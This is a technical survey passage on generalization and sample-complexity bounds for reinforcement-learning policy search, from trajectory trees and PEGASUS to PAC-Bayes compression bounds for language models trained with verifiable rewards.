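$$\mathfrak R_m(\Pi)=\mathbb E_{T,\sigma}\Big[\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i\,R(\pi,T_i)\Big]$$

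is an ordinary Rademacher complexity in which each tree plays the part of an example. Symmetrization works as well, since swapping a tree with its ghost copy swaps the scores of all policies together.

With total rewards between 0 and 1, a finite policy class therefore requires the same sample size as a finite class in supervised learning. A learner needs 878 trees to estimate the values of $2^{20}$ policies to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence, the same as the number of labelled examples needed to estimate the error rates of $2^{20}$ classifiers that accurately.

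### Why few trees are enough for infinite classes

For an infinite class of policies with two actions, Kearns and colleagues adapt the counting argument behind the VC dimension. A policy is a yes/no function of the history so far, so the class has a VC dimension $d$. If two policies score differently on some tree, they must choose different actions at some node of that tree. The $m$ trees have at most $m\,2^H$ nodes at which a policy chooses, so the number of different score patterns is at most the number of ways the class can label that many histories:

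$$\Big(\frac{e\,m\,2^H}{d}\Big)^d .$$

Massart's lemma takes the logarithm of this count, which includes the exponential $2^H$, so the number of trees needed grows only linearly with the horizon, on the order of $(Hd+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$. For a class of VC dimension 10 and 100,000 trees, the lemma bounds the Rademacher complexity by 0.045 when the horizon is 1 and by 0.069 when it is 20.

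To handle randomized policies, the simulator also draws a number $r$ uniformly between 0 and 1 at each state, and a policy that would take the first action with probability $q$ takes it exactly when $r\le q$. The tree then includes the policy's randomness, and the policy becomes a deterministic function of the history and $r$. For more than two actions, Li replaces the VC dimension with the Natarajan dimension, its counterpart for functions with several possible outputs.

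### Where the cost went

With two actions and 20 steps, each tree takes $2+4+\dots+2^{20}$, or about 2.1 million, calls to the generative model, and 878 trees take 1.8 billion. The binary tree with one rewarded leaf is a deterministic environment, so all its trajectory trees are identical and a single one gives the exact value of every policy. The Rademacher average over 878 trees is about 0.013, compared with 0.5 for the reweighted scores on 878 random episodes. But building even one tree requires trying every leaf. Trajectory trees reduce the number of samples needed but make each sample much larger, and the no-free-lunch bound still holds because it counts calls.

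The saving over reweighting is modest. For ten steps with two actions each and $2^{1000}$ policies, an accuracy of 0.1 takes about 35,000 trees with 2,046 simulator calls each, or 71 million calls. Reweighting needed 147 million episodes of ten steps, about 20 times as many transitions. Both totals contain the factor $A^H$. Li notes that the learner can skip every node that no policy in the class reaches, which makes the trees much smaller for some special classes.

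Kearns and colleagues also suggest that a learner searching the class step by step can save simulator calls by building the trees lazily, adding a node only when the policy under consideration reaches it. Each new candidate policy then requires at most $H$ calls per tree, or at most 17,560 calls for 878 trees of depth 20. The accuracy guarantee still covers the whole class, because the unbuilt nodes could have been drawn at any time.

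Lazy trees do not always reduce the number of simulator calls. Evaluating 1,000 candidates with them takes up to 17.6 million calls. A learner that ran a fresh batch of episodes for each candidate would need 530 episodes per candidate, or 10.6 million transitions in total, because its guarantee has to cover only the 1,000 policies it tried. Lazy trees need fewer calls when successive candidates differ only slightly and share most of their paths, as they often do in a local search.

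### PEGASUS: drawing the random numbers in advance

A computer simulation is usually a deterministic program that calls a random-number generator. In *PEGASUS*, Ng and Jordan (2000) draw the random numbers beforehand. They assume a function $g(s,a,p)$ that returns the next state, where $p$ is one or more random numbers between 0 and 1. If $p$ is uniform, $g(s,a,p)$ has the distribution $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$. In the two-room game, $g$ returns room B for the action "right" if $p\le0.8$ and room A otherwise.

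A scenario consists of a start state and a list of random numbers $p_1,p_2,\dots$, one for each step. Once the scenario is fixed, so is the whole episode of any deterministic policy:

$$s_{h+1}=g\big(s_h,\pi(s_h),p_h\big).$$

The learner draws $m$ scenarios and scores each policy by its average total reward over them. This score is a deterministic function of the policy, so the learner can use any standard optimization method to search for the policy with the highest score.

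A scenario is a compact form of trajectory tree that determines what would happen after every possible sequence of actions but takes only $H$ numbers to store. Nodes at the same depth have independent outcomes in a trajectory tree but share a random number in a scenario. This changes the correlations between different policies' scores but not the distribution of each policy's score, so the proof for trees applies unchanged.

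Ng and Jordan multiply a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, for some discount factor $\gamma<1$, so rewards beyond roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps matter little. For two actions and a policy class of VC dimension $d$, they show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimates for all policies are within $\varepsilon$ of their true values once the number of scenarios exceeds a polynomial in $d$, $1/\varepsilon$, $\log(1/\delta)$, $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the largest reward. The state space can be infinite and the transitions arbitrarily complicated.

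The number of random numbers needed drops from exponential to polynomial, but this count leaves out calls to $g$. In the tree with one rewarded leaf, a single scenario fixes the value of every policy, but the learner still has to run policies until one reaches the leaf. PEGASUS guarantees that the best policy on the scenarios is good in the real environment, but it doesn't bound how hard that policy is to find. It also requires control over the random-number generator, which is possible with a software simulator but not with a physical robot that someone carries back to its starting position.

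### When a simple policy class is not simple

With two actions, a finite set of scenarios produces a finite list of histories, and a policy's choices on that list determine all its scores. The list becomes infinite when actions are continuous, such as steering angles or motor torques.

Ng and Jordan show that uniform convergence can fail even for a simple class with infinitely many actions, in which each policy always takes the same action. In their example the first step leads to a state with reward $+1$ or a state with reward $-1$, each with probability one half, whatever the action, so every policy has value 0. The simulator $g$ is written so that action $i$ leads to the bad state when the random number $p$ falls in a set $U_i$ of total length one half. The list $U_1,U_2,\dots$ contains every such set made of finitely many intervals with rational endpoints. However many scenarios the learner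 draws, some $U_i$ contains none of the drawn numbers, and the corresponding policy has an estimated value of 1. In Rademacher terms, for any pattern of signs, some policy's rewards match it, so the complexity on the scenarios is 1, the largest possible. If $g$ instead used the rule "bad state when $p\le0.5$" for every action, the environment would be the same but the estimates would converge uniformly.

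Ng and Jordan found a milder version of this effect in a five-by-five grid with noisy moves, where they compared all 65,536 policies that choose a direction from eight possible observations. Scrambling the random numbers inside $g$ made the chosen policies somewhat worse for the same number of scenarios. The gap was small, as it must be for a finite class, because the logarithm of the class size limits the error however complex $g$ is.

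Bartlett and Tewari (2006), in *Sample complexity of policy search with known dynamics*, found a deeper difficulty that arises even when the environment is simple and completely known. Evaluating a policy over several steps means applying the policy to a state, the dynamics to the result, the policy to the next state, and so on. The class of these compositions has to be simple, but it can be complex even when the policy class is simple.

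Policies with continuous actions need complexity measures for real-valued functions. The pseudo-dimension of a class is the largest number of points that can each be given a threshold so that functions in the class lie above and below the thresholds in every possible pattern. The fat-shattering dimension at scale $\varepsilon$ also requires the functions to clear the thresholds by at least $\varepsilon$. In supervised learning, uniform convergence follows if the pseudo-dimension is finite or if the fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale.

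In Bartlett and Tewari's first counterexample, the state is a number between $-1$ and $1$, the reward is the state itself, and an action shifts the state by any chosen amount. A policy therefore amounts to a function $f$ from the current state to the next one. Only the start state is random. The class has one function $f_T$ for each finite set $T$ of numbers between 0 and 1:

- A negative state goes to $-1$, and the state 0 stays at 0.
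- A positive state in $T$ goes to exactly 0.
- Any other positive state goes to a number just below 0, no lower than $-\varepsilon_1$.

After one step from a positive start, all these policies give almost the same state, to within $\varepsilon_1$, which can be as small as one likes. The fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale. After two steps the picture changes completely. A start in $T$ has reached 0 and stays there, while every other start has slipped below 0 and then dropped to $-1$, where it stays:

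$$f_T(f_T(x))=\begin{cases}0&\text{if }x\in T,\\-1&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad 0<x\le1.$$

Since $T$ can be any finite set, the two-step functions fit every pattern on any finite sample. Their Rademacher complexity is 0.5 for every sample size, while the complexity for a single step from a positive start is at most $\varepsilon_1$.

To see what this does to learning, suppose that the start state is one of a million points between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and that the learner does not know which points they are. The policy whose $T$ contains all of them always ends up at 0. A learner that has seen 1,000 starts can put those into $T$, but it has no way to guess the rest, so its policy fails on at least 99.9 percent of new starts. Bartlett and Tewari prove that for every method of choosing a policy from a sample there is a distribution of start states on which its expected shortfall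 from the best policy is at least

$$\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}-2\varepsilon_1 .$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, the first term is 8.1, which equals the loss from staying at $-1$ instead of 0 from the second step onwards, so the learner gains essentially nothing from the sample.

Their second example uses a class with pseudo-dimension 1, the smallest possible for a class with more than one function. Each policy encodes a set $T$ in the digits of the next state, interleaved with the digits of the current state. At the following step, every policy applies the same fixed rule, which decodes both numbers and checks whether the original state was in $T$. On positive states the one-step functions differ only by a constant shift, so they cannot shatter even two points, but two steps again produce every finite set. Bartlett and Tewari admit that this example is more contrived than the first, but it shows that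 bounding a stricter dimension of the policy class alone is not enough for uniform convergence.

### Conditions that do suffice

Two kinds of assumption limit the complexity of the compositions. Ng and Jordan assume smoothness. Their one-step functions $f_\pi(s,p)=g(s,\pi(s),p)$ combine the policy with the simulator, and each coordinate of the next state must come from a class of pseudo-dimension at most $d$. These functions must also be Lipschitz, meaning that inputs at a distance $x$ give outputs at most $Bx$ apart for some constant $B$, and so must the reward. The number of scenarios needed is then polynomial in $d$, the dimension of the state, the number of random inputs, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/(1-\gamma)$ and $\log B$.

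Smoothness helps because a small error in the state grows by a factor of at most $B$ per step, or $B^H$ over an episode. The proof can therefore replace the infinite class with a finite one that approximates each step to an accuracy of about $\varepsilon/B^H$. The size of the finite class grows like a power of $B^H/\varepsilon$, but the sample size depends on its logarithm, which grows only like $H\log B$. The guarantee fails for the functions $f_T$ because of a single jump. They are Lipschitz with constant 1 everywhere except at 0, where an arbitrarily small difference in the state becomes a difference of 1.

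Bartlett and Tewari's own condition limits the computation needed to simulate an episode. Suppose that $d$ real numbers specify a policy, and that simulating each action, transition and reward takes at most $\tau$ arithmetic operations and comparisons. Then an episode takes at most $6\tau H$ operations. A theorem by Goldberg and Jerrum bounds the complexity of a class in terms of the number of operations needed to compute its members. It gives a pseudo-dimension of at most $4d(6\tau H+3)$ for the total reward as a function of the start state and the random numbers. Composing the steps of an episode only adds operations, so the bound grows linearly in $H$. The bound does not apply to the functions $f_T$, because $T$ can have any number of points and no fixed number of operations can check membership in every such set.

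The condition allows jumps and covers some simple cases that the smoothness condition misses, such as linear systems with added noise and unbounded actions. But for a policy with ten parameters, 100 operations per call, a horizon of 50 and total rewards scaled to at most 1, the explicit bound requires about 460 billion episodes to reach an accuracy of 0.1. In practice, Ng and Jordan used only 30 scenarios to train a policy to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal one kilometre away, with 30 adjustable weights and extra rewards for progress. In 500 test rides with policies from ten training runs, none covered more than about 1.07 km. Earlier work on the same simulator had reported distances of about 7 km, with a single best trial of 1.7 km. The theorems show what can go wrong, but their constants don't indicate how many scenarios a real problem needs.

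### The planning horizon as a limit on the policy class

When the number of states is small, a learner can build a simulator by estimating the environment from samples, then compute the best policy for that simulator. This policy can overfit to the estimated environment. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) uses this overfitting to explain the practice of planning with a smaller discount factor than the one that defines the task, which practitioners had long justified on the grounds that it requires less computation.

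Suppose the rewards are fixed and the transitions can vary freely. Let $\Pi_\gamma$ be the set of policies that are optimal for some choice of transitions under discount factor $\gamma$. At $\gamma=0$ only the immediate reward counts, so $\Pi_\gamma$ contains a single policy if there are no ties. The set can only grow as $\gamma$ rises. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, it contains at least $A^{S-2}$ of the $A^S$ deterministic policies, as long as the best available reward is not the same in every state.

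The proof that the set grows starts with a policy that is optimal for some transitions with $\gamma=0.5$. Suppose the environment is slowed down, so that at each step it stays in the same state with probability about 0.89 and otherwise moves as before. With $\gamma=0.9$, every policy's value in the slowed environment is its old value times the same constant, so the same policy is still optimal.

Let $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ be the discount factor of the task itself, and suppose that the learner has $n$ samples of each state-action pair and rewards of at most 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss from planning with $\gamma$ in the estimated environment is at most

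$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}+\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2SA\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}} .$$

The first term is the error from short-sighted planning, and it falls as $\gamma$ rises. The second is the error from using a larger policy class, which rises with $\gamma$ but shrinks with more data. The best $\gamma$ is therefore intermediate and increases with the amount of data.

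Jiang and colleagues also prove a version of their bound that replaces $|\Pi_\gamma|$ with a Rademacher complexity. The definition applies here because next states sampled from one state-action pair are independent draws from one fixed distribution. However, the function class consists of the values $r+\gamma V^\pi(s')$ in the true environment, which the learner does not know. Jiang and colleagues observe in simulations that this complexity rises with $\gamma$, but they do not prove it.

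The bound is numerically weak. With ten states, two actions and $\gamma_{\text{eval}}=0.99$, values range up to 100, and it takes roughly a million samples of every state-action pair before any choice of $\gamma$ brings the bound below 50. The experiments are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of that size and gave the learner between 5 and 50 episodes of ten steps. The loss was U-shaped in $\gamma$, like test error in supervised learning, and the best $\gamma$ rose with the amount of data but stayed well below 0.99. Choosing $\gamma$ by cross-validation came close to the best fixed value at each sample size. The pattern also held for a planner that searches ahead in an accurate simulator with a limited number of simulated episodes. Its best search depth was intermediate and grew with the number of episodes.

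### Evaluating every policy from logged data

Estimating the environment also works with offline data. *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Bai and Wang, 2020) studies when such data suffice to evaluate all policies at once. The learner estimates each transition probability by its observed frequency in $n$ episodes from a logging policy $\mu$, then computes the value of any policy in the estimated environment.

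How informative the records are depends on

$$d_m=\min\{d^\mu_h(s,a):\ d^\mu_h(s,a)>0\},$$

the smallest positive probability with which the logging policy produces any state-action pair at any step. The logging policy must also cover everything that the policies under evaluation can reach. In the two-room game with two actions in each room, a logging policy that makes every choice by a fair coin toss reaches room B and opens the box there with probability $0.5\times0.8\times0.5=0.2$, and no other pair is rarer, so $d_m=0.2$. If it goes right only one time in a hundred, $d_m$ drops to 0.004, and the bounds ask for 50 times as many episodes.

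The error of an estimate has a convenient form. Leaving aside errors in the rewards and the starting distribution, it equals

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\sum_{s,a}\hat d^\pi_h(s,a)\sum_{s'}\big(\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)-P_h(s'\mid s,a)\big)V^\pi_{h+1}(s').$$

Hats mark estimated quantities. At each step, the error in the estimated transitions is weighted by how often the policy visits each state-action pair and how much the next state affects later reward. Errors at different steps partly cancel, to a degree that depends on how many policies the learner evaluates at once. Yin and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 at each step, so $\varepsilon$ is on a scale from 0 to $H$. They obtain the following numbers of episodes, up to logarithmic factors and for large enough samples.

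| Policies evaluated together | Episodes for accuracy $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|
| One fixed policy | $H^2/(d_m\varepsilon^2)$ |
| All policies close to the best one in the estimated environment | $H^3/(d_m\varepsilon^2)$ |
| All deterministic policies | $H^3S/(d_m\varepsilon^2)$ |
| All policies, including randomized ones | $H^4S/(d_m\varepsilon^2)$ |

The third row follows from the first by the same argument as for finite classes of classifiers. There are $A^{HS}$ deterministic policies, and the logarithm of that number contributes the extra factor $HS$. The second row avoids this factor because the best policy in the estimated environment can be analysed one step at a time. Its estimated value from step $h+1$ onwards depends only on data from later steps, which are independent of the errors in the estimated transitions at step $h$. "Close" here means that the estimated values differ by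 at most $\sqrt{H/S}$ at every state.

The second row is also the relevant one for finding a good policy. A learner that solves the estimated environment finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal after about $H^3/(d_m\varepsilon^2)$ episodes, and Yin and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The same lower bound applies to evaluating all deterministic policies together, where it is a factor of $S$ below their upper bound.

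For the tree with one rewarded leaf, random logging gives $d_m=2^{-20}$, so $1/d_m$ is again about a million. The policy classes in the table are also defined without reference to any hypothesis class a learner might choose, and the number of states and the coverage of the logging policy govern the sample size. Yin and colleagues write that a natural complexity measure for policy classes in reinforcement learning "remains elusive".

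## Generalization bounds computed for neural-network policies

Fixing the random numbers in advance gives a policy class an ordinary Rademacher complexity, which bounds how far the average reward in training can exceed the expected reward. For a neural network, this bound may still be vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out, as when it guarantees a success rate of at least −300 percent. For large networks, bounds based on the size of the policy class are usually vacuous.

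### Smoothness constants and parameter counts

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, split the gap between training and test reward into two parts. The intrinsic error comes from training on only $n$ episodes, and it arises even if the training and test environments are identical. The external error comes from a change in the environment. To bound the intrinsic error, they fixed the random numbers in advance, as in PEGASUS, and used the Rademacher complexity of the total reward.

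For a policy with $m$ adjustable weights, they bound this complexity by a constant times $\beta\sqrt{m/n}$. The factor $\beta$ measures how much the total reward can change when the weights change:

$$\beta=L_r\,L_a\,K_\theta\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,\frac{\nu^t-1}{\nu-1},\qquad \nu=L_s+L_aK_s .$$

Here $T$ is the last step, and the other constants measure how strongly the reward responds to the state ($L_r$), the next state to the current state ($L_s$) and the action ($L_a$), and the action to the weights ($K_\theta$) and the state ($K_s$). A small change in the weights alters an action, which shifts the next state, and each later step multiplies the shift by up to $\nu$. With $T=128$, no discounting and $L_r=L_a=K_\theta=1$, $\beta$ is 1,190 for $\nu=0.9$, 8,256 for $\nu=1$ and about 22 million for $\nu=1.1$.

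Some of this growth comes from the method of proof. Ng and Jordan's covering argument for smooth simulators puts the compounding constant inside a logarithm. The factor $\sqrt{m/n}$ is harder to avoid. In their simulations, Wang and colleagues trained policies on 128 episodes. For the smallest network, with 65,600 weights, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is about 23, and the measured gap between training and test reward was 0.20. For the largest, with 1.1 million weights, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is about 93, and the gap was 0.42. The gap roughly doubled while this factor in the bound quadrupled. Making the policy smoother improved the measure of smoothness 67-fold but reduced the gap only from 0.55 to 0.47.

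The external error compounds in the same way. Shifting the starting states had little effect in the simulations, but a shift in the transitions, which acts at every step, raised the gap from 11 to 73,300 as the shift grew from 1 to 1,000. *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) extended this part of the analysis to policies that act on images. When the test images contain distractions such as a new background, its bound depends mainly on how much the distraction changes the network's internal representation of the image.

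Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their Rademacher bound cannot explain why networks with more weights than data points generalize. They pointed to work on supervised learning that first compresses the network, and left open whether this would also work in reinforcement learning.

### A penalty for each hypothesis

The finite-class bound allows the same error for every hypothesis, because it divides the failure probability $\delta$ equally among them. The division need not be equal. Before seeing any data, assign each hypothesis $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow it a failure probability of $\delta P(h)$. Hoeffding's inequality for a loss between 0 and 1 and $m$ examples then gives, for all hypotheses at once with probability at least $1-\delta$,

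$$L(h)\ \le\ \hat L_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/P(h))+\log(1/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

With equal weights, the penalty term is the usual $\log|\mathcal F|$. A natural choice of unequal weights comes from data compression, using a fixed code that writes every hypothesis as a string of bits so that no string is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the numbers $2^{-\text{length}}$ then add up to at most 1, so they can serve as weights. A hypothesis with a code of $C$ bits has a penalty term of $C\log 2$, however many other hypotheses the class contains.

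This is the simplest case of a PAC-Bayes bound. Such bounds compare a distribution over hypotheses fixed before seeing the data (the prior) with one chosen afterwards (the posterior), and here the posterior puts all its weight on one hypothesis. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) used the idea for image classifiers, with the size of the compressed network as the code length. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) tightened the bound, guaranteeing an error of at most 58.2 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes where guessing is wrong 90 percent of the time. That bound is not vacuous, but it is far above the true error of a good classifier. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained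 language models, treating whole documents as independent examples because the words within a document are not independent.

### Sampled text as a deterministic function

In July 2026, Zhu, Alur and Kang extended the method to large policies trained by reinforcement learning, specifically language models, in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model receives a prompt, such as a maths problem, and writes a response. A program checks the response and returns a reward, usually 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not.

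Text generation is a long decision process in which each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. The model is the policy. At each step it gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a score $\ell(v)$ and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{\ell(v)/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ controls how random the choice is. The distribution of responses therefore changes with the weights, which is the usual obstacle to evaluating all policies on one sample.

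The Gumbel-max trick moves the randomness out of the policy. For each token, draw a number $\xi(v)$ from the standard Gumbel distribution, which has the same form whatever the model, and choose

$$y=\arg\max_v\big(\ell(v)/\tau+\xi(v)\big).$$

The chosen token has exactly the required distribution. Suppose a model writes "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3. The scores differ by $\log(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$, so the model writes "no" when the noise for "no" exceeds the noise for "yes" by more than 0.85, which happens 30 percent of the time. For a second model with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the threshold is 0.41. If the noise for "no" is larger by 0.5, the first model writes "yes" and the second writes "no". Choosing every token this way makes the whole response a deterministic function $g(x,\xi;h)$ of the prompt $x$, the noise $\xi$ and the model $h$.

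According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), typical reinforcement-learning problems violate the two basic assumptions of PAC-Bayes bounds, that losses are bounded and that data are independent. Both hold in this problem, because the checker's rewards are bounded and the prompts are drawn independently of each other and of the model. The experimenter can also run any model on any prompt, as with a simulator, so one sample of prompts and noise can score every model.

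### The bound term by term

Let $R(h)$ be the expected reward of model $h$ on a new prompt, and $\hat R(h)$ its average reward on $m$ training prompts with $n$ responses to each. Theorem 1 of Zhu and colleagues states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ satisfies

$$R(h)\ \ge\ \hat R(h)-\Delta\Big(1+\frac1{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C(h)\log2+2\log C(h)+\log(2/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

- $\Delta$ is the range of the reward, which is 1 for right-or-wrong answers.
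- $C(h)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the change that training made to the base model. The base model itself costs nothing, since it was fixed beforehand.
- $2\log C(h)$ pays for marking where the code ends.
- $\log(2/\delta)$ is the price of confidence, and $2m$ comes from Hoeffding's inequality, as in supervised learning.
- The factor $1+1/\sqrt n$ combines two errors. The 1 covers the difference between the training prompts and new ones, and $1/\sqrt n$ covers the randomness of the responses.

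Zhu and colleagues call the error from the prompts "extrinsic" and the error from the responses "intrinsic". Both belong to what Wang and colleagues call intrinsic error, because neither involves a change of environment.

A Rademacher complexity used in place of $C(h)$ would depend on everything the class can do. A class of networks with billions of free weights can fit almost any pattern of signs on half a million prompts, so its complexity is close to the maximum. The description length depends only on the trained model. It also avoids the problem of composition, in which simple one-step functions combine into a complex class over several steps. A model's response may depend on its weights in arbitrarily complicated ways over thousands of tokens, but there are still at most $2^{7000}$ models with a 7,000-bit description.

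### Compressing the trained model

The bound is useful only if the description is very short. With 450,000 prompts, the penalty reaches 100 percentage points at about a million bits. The standard way to adapt a language model while training few parameters is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) puts the smallest ordinary LoRA for an eight-billion-weight model at three million trained parameters, so even at one bit per parameter the description would be too long.

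Morris and colleagues' alternative, TinyLoRA, builds each correction from fixed matrices, some taken from the frozen weights and others produced by a random generator with a known seed. Only the few coefficients that combine them are trained. With 13 trained numbers, reinforcement learning raised a seven-billion-weight model's score on a set of school maths problems from 76 to 91 percent, while supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83 percent. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model has to learn every detail of the solutions in supervised training, while a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information per response.

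Zhu and colleagues combine TinyLoRA with distillation and quantization. They first use reinforcement learning to train a teacher model with an ordinary LoRA, large enough to learn well. They then train a student with a TinyLoRA adapter by on-policy distillation. The student writes responses and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, which provides much more information than one reward per response. Finally, they round the student's trained parameters to a few shared values. The theorem does not restrict how training finds the model, so the teacher's size does not count toward the bound.

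The base model for both teacher and student is Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about four billion weights. The student's adapter has 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in all, and each number takes one of five levels. For the maths student, an arithmetic code, which uses fewer bits for more common levels, stores these numbers in 7,642 bits. The values of the five levels take another 16 bits each, and 4 bits record the number of levels, for which Zhu and colleagues tried ten options. The total is 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte.

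### One bound by hand

Running a model on every training prompt is expensive, so Zhu and colleagues estimate the average reward from 4,096 randomly chosen prompts with 64 responses each. This adds a term for the sampling error and changes $\log(2/\delta)$ to $\log(3/\delta)$. For maths there are 456,285 prompts, and $\delta=0.05$. The terms under the root are

$$7726\log2+2\log7726+\log60\approx5355+18+4=5377 .$$

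Dividing by $2m=912{,}570$ and taking the square root gives 0.0768, and the factor $1+1/\sqrt{64}=1.125$ raises this to 0.086. The sampling term is $\sqrt{\log60/8192}\approx0.022$. So the guaranteed accuracy on new maths problems is 10.9 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy. The same calculation for the other domains gives:

| Domain | Prompts | Description (bits) | Penalty for description (points) | Total penalty (points) |
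|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 8.6 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| Database queries (text-to-SQL) | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.7 | 6.0 |

These totals match the range of 6 to 11 points that Zhu and colleagues report. The guaranteed accuracies are 9 to 51 points above the measured accuracy of the untrained base model, so the bounds show that the students' learning carries over to new problems of the same kind. An ordinary LoRA on the same base model gave vacuous bounds at every level of rounding. An ordinary LoRA on a smaller model with two billion weights gave bounds below that model's untrained accuracy.

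Most of the improvement comes from making the adapter small before training. The student's numbers can be filled in $5^{3984}$ ways, and giving each way the same code length, instead of using the arithmetic code, would raise the description penalty only from 8.6 to 9.5 points in maths. The arithmetic code matters more in programming, where the penalty would rise from 5.5 to 9.0 points because over 80 percent of the numbers take a single level close to zero.

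### Comparison with a held-out test

When data are plentiful, a held-out test gives a simpler guarantee. Each training stage ran for 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, so the final runs for the maths student used at most 25,600 of the 456,285 prompts. If the student were tested on 4,096 prompts that played no part in training, Hoeffding's inequality for a single hypothesis would give a guarantee 1.9 points below the measured accuracy, compared with 10.9 points for the compression bound. The same test would work for the teacher without compression. After distillation and rounding, the students keep only 84 to 97 percent of their teachers' accuracy.

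Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, compare compression bounds with held-out test guarantees for language models that classify responses as safe or unsafe. They argue that a held-out test gives the same guarantee to any two models with the same test error, so it cannot show which properties of a model help it generalize. In practice, compression bounds are most useful when labelled data are scarce. On a benchmark with 792 examples, the compression bound was better by up to 0.27 when the held-out set was very small. Once the held-out set reached about 10 percent of the data, the held-out test gave the better guarantee.

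The experiments also confirm that the bounds depend heavily on compression. Ordinary LoRA gave vacuous bounds in every case, even with 300,567 examples, because its adapters took 0.8 million to 28 million bits to describe. The paper's method can describe an adapter for an eight-billion-weight model in 80 bits. On the largest benchmark, its upper bound on the error was 17 to 23 percent, depending on the model, but its actual error was 2 to 7 percentage points higher than ordinary LoRA's.

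### Where the guarantees stop

The bounds of Zhu and colleagues cover new prompts from the training distribution. A separate theorem covers other domains, but it requires labelled prompts from the new domain. Because the model was chosen without those prompts, the theorem has no description-length term and is a held-out test. With this test, the maths student's guaranteed accuracy on general-knowledge questions was 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy, while the database student's guaranteed accuracy on maths was 4.0 points below the base model's.

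The theorem also assumes that the base model is independent of the training prompts. Many of the maths problems come from a public collection released in 2024, and Qwen3.5 appeared in February 2026, so its developers may have used some of them in pretraining. If so, the measured accuracy could overstate the accuracy on new problems, and a held-out test drawn from the same collection would have the same flaw. It is also unclear whether the method scales. Zhu and colleagues point out that many deployed models have far more than four billion weights, and nobody has shown that such models can keep their reward under the same compression.

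If the environment is random, the proof also requires that its replies can be written as a fixed function of noise that doesn't depend on the policy. Most tasks in the experiments have a single response and a deterministic checker. The database task allows up to five rounds of queries, but the database always gives the same reply to the same query, so the exchange is still a deterministic function of prompt, noise and model. Zhu and colleagues exclude environments that change over time, such as live online services.

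Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, avoid fixed noise altogether. They work with recorded trajectories and a distribution $\rho$ over policy weights, which they compare with a prior $\mu$. For rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and $N$ long trajectories, their bound on the gap between estimated and true value is approximately

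$$\sqrt{\frac{R_{\max}^2\,\tau_{\min}}{N(1-\gamma^2)}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\mu)+\log\frac{\sqrt2}{\delta}\Big)} .$$

The KL divergence measures how far $\rho$ has moved from $\mu$, and the mixing time $\tau_{\min}$ is the number of steps after which the state of the process barely depends on where it started. With $\gamma=0.99$, rewards of at most 1, 1,000 trajectories and a divergence of 100, total discounted rewards can reach 100. The gap is then about 7 for a mixing time of 10 and 72 for a mixing time of 1,000. The learner has to estimate the mixing time, and Zitouni and colleagues warn that an estimate that is too low makes the certificate overconfident. In tests on simulated walking and running robots, their certified returns rose during training along with the measured ones.

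### Certifying a policy and finding one

The compression bound, like uniform convergence, holds for all models at once. A learner that searched all $5^{3984}$ possible adapters for the highest guaranteed reward would therefore find one nearly as good as any adapter with a short description, but that search is infeasible. In practice, training follows the reward signal step by step, and the bound only guarantees a level of reward for the final model.

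When Zhu and colleagues trained the tiny adapter directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, the class of adapters and the theorem were the same as before, but the guaranteed accuracy was 15 percent lower on average because training found worse models. This drop cannot be predicted from the bound before training, because the bound depends on $\hat R(h)$, which is known only afterward.

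The tree with one rewarded leaf is the extreme case. A policy there takes 20 bits to describe, and one episode evaluates it exactly. Until the learner finds the leaf, its policy has value 0, and it can certify that value exactly. The bound has no term for the number of episodes needed to find the leaf.

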